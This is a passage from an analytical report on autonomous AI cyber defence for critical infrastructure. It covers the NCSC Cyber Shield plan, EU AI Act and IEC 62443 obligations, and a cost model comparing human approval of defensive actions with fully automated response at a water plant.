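The UK government wants to use automated defence on a much larger scale. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response". "Red" agents would search networks for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them in real time. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the agents would operate across critical infrastructure under the control of the organisations that own it.

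The NCSC's Cyber Shield plan depends on AI reliable enough for system owners to authorise it to make "safe, reliable, and significant real-time changes" (ITPro, *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*). Such changes would go well beyond the low-risk tasks to which joint guidance from the UK and its partners would limit agents today. The plan and the guidance are compatible if the first is a future goal and the second is about current technology. The NCSC acknowledges that parts of the plan depend on significant further research. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not.

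The timetable is vague. In May 2026, the director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, presented plans for a system that would be running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. The NCSC set out the details in July but gave no dates. It promised only to "test, iterate, scale", starting with defenders in government and critical sectors.

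Keeping each agent under its owner's control should prevent a central mistake from directly shutting down every water company. But Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the agents would also share information about attacks in real time. If one company's agent wrongly reported a harmless maintenance program as malicious, agents elsewhere might block it at the same time. This would be a common-cause failure like the CrowdStrike outage, even though each owner had authorised its own agent. Owners could reduce the risk by requiring some local evidence before an agent acts on a shared report, though this would slow the response to a real attack.

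The NCSC advises taking interim measures rather than waiting for Cyber Shield. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that in November, responding to the growing use of automated attack tools such as ARTEX, the NCSC said AI-based defence would eventually be the best answer but needed time to mature. These tools mostly exploit basic weaknesses such as default passwords and leaked login details. One interim measure is to plant fake login details where no legitimate user would go. Almost any use of them would be suspicious, so an alarm from such a trap should have a much higher posterior probability of being a real attack than an ordinary alert. Such alarms could be among the first that a plant lets software act on.

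### European law and the industrial standard

The EU's AI Act (2024) gives suppliers and users of "high-risk" AI duties that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include AI intended as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

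These duties probably would not apply to the water plant's defender. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the safety components of critical infrastructure. It gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component. A defender that only cuts off a workstation is covered by the exclusion. A product that also monitors chlorine levels and adjusts the dosing might not be, because its purpose is no longer solely cybersecurity.

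A supplier cannot be certain that the exclusion applies, because it appears in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Article 3's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. A defender that leaves a chlorine controller without a working program could meet that definition. Regulators will probably still follow the recital, because it addresses cyber security more specifically.

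Even if the defender counted as high-risk, the Act would not require a person to approve each action. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting its output too much, override it and stop it. The oversight must match the system's risk and autonomy. A human on the loop could therefore be enough, as long as that person has time to intervene. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which suppliers must declare in the instructions, but it sets no minimum.

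IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control systems, is in some ways more demanding. Under Part 3-3 (2013), a security measure, whether or not it uses AI, must not harm an "essential function" of a high-availability system unless a risk assessment supports doing so. Essential functions maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. They include safety shutdowns, process control, and the operators' ability to see and operate the process.

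The standard also has specific rules that engineers can test. Security controls must not lock out accounts used for essential functions, even temporarily. Essential functions must also continue if a network zone's boundary closes and cuts the zone off. Under the first rule, a defender at the water plant could not disable the account that operators use to control the pumps. Engineers could check the second rule by disconnecting the control network during a planned test and seeing whether the pumps and chlorine dosing keep working.

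The workstation is a harder case because the plant normally runs without it, but an engineer might need it to restore a failed controller. The risk assessment would have to consider both situations when deciding whether the workstation is essential. IEC 62443 can be used to identify actions that need special justification, but not to show that a defender is reliable enough to take them, because it gives no acceptable frequency for a harmful false action.

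### Is approval worth the delay?

Agencies that want human approval for serious actions give two main reasons. An operator often has information that the software lacks, such as who is on call. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that taking part in decisions keeps staff practised for emergencies, and that people who rely heavily on AI may forget how to run the equipment manually.

Critics reply that a person is too slow. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, expects security teams working at human speed to struggle against automated attacks. His company sells security products, so he has an interest in the argument, but he also warns that in OT the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. The agencies partly accept this point about speed. In *Careful adoption*, they say agents can act faster than people can monitor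 them, and ASD's ACSC supports running several prepared responses at machine speed, with human oversight for high-impact decisions.

Approval can also become a formality. ASD's ACSC lists "oversight fatigue" as a risk but does not estimate how often a tired reviewer makes mistakes. The agent in *SIR-Bench* accepted roughly a quarter of false alarms, about the same share as human analysts do, so a reviewer may well approve a similar share of false actions. The operator studies that Axelsson cites suggest that people can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a device after too many false alarms. This evidence is indirect, because neither source measured people approving defensive actions in a plant.

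Fatigue causes different mistakes depending on how the request is designed. A tired operator who ignores requests will leave attacks unanswered if the defender waits for someone to press "approve", but will allow false actions if it acts unless someone objects within five minutes.

A calculation for the water plant shows how the errors caught compare with the minutes lost. As before, an average false cut costs $52,000, a successful attack costs $5 million, and the defender detects 0.45 serious attacks a year. Suppose the time between the alarm and the damage is equally likely to be anything up to an hour. Each minute of waiting then lets one more attack in 60 succeed. If a reviewer takes m minutes, approves a share a of correct cuts and rejects a share c of false ones, the yearly value of the defender in millions of dollars is

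0.45 × 5 × a(1 − m/60) − F(1 − c) × 0.052,

where F is the number of false cuts that the defender proposes each year. The table assumes that the reviewer approves 97 percent of correct cuts and rejects 73 percent of false ones, close to the agent's scores in *SIR-Bench*. A negative value means that the plant would be better off without the defender.

| Arrangement | Value with 88 false proposals a year | Value with 5 false proposals a year |
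|---|---|---|
| No approval | −$2.33 million | +$1.99 million |
| Approval after 2 minutes | +$0.87 million | +$2.04 million |
| Approval after 10 minutes | +$0.58 million | +$1.75 million |
| Approval after 30 minutes | −$0.14 million | +$1.02 million |

Human approval turns the less accurate defender from a harmful product into a useful one if the answer arrives within about 26 minutes, but is worthwhile for the more accurate defender only if the answer arrives within about three minutes. The agencies' advice therefore suits the defenders that plants can buy or build today if those defenders make many false proposals, and the critics' argument gets stronger as accuracy improves.

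A reviewer who approves everything is worse than no reviewer, because the plant suffers every false cut and also responds late to every attack. With 88 false proposals a year and a ten-minute delay, the plant would lose $2.7 million a year. At that delay, the defender is worth running only if the reviewer rejects at least 60 percent of false proposals. The assumed rate of 73 percent is not far above this, so moderate fatigue could remove the whole benefit.

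The result also depends on the speed of the attack, which nobody has measured for a plant like this. If the time between alarm and damage is equally likely to be anything up to ten hours, a ten-minute wait for approval would let only one attack in 60 succeed. Requiring approval would then be worthwhile even for the more accurate defender, whose value would be $2.08 million with approval and $1.99 million without it. Measuring the time between alarm and damage in realistic exercises would do more to settle the dispute than further general claims about machine speed.

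A reviewer's accuracy depends on having information that the defence software lacks. A reviewer who sees only the same three log entries will tend to make the same mistake as the software, but one who can phone the on-call engineer and ask whether they made the 02:40 login may settle the matter in a minute. In that case, the plant might gain more from an accurate list of phone numbers than from a better explanation of the software's reasoning.

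The plant could also require approval earlier. Many controllers have a physical key switch that blocks program changes unless someone turns it. If the plant normally keeps the switch locked, an attacker who takes over the workstation cannot rewrite the dosing program remotely, so the defender does not have to stop the download in time. But an engineer would have to visit the controller before every program change, including an urgent one at night.
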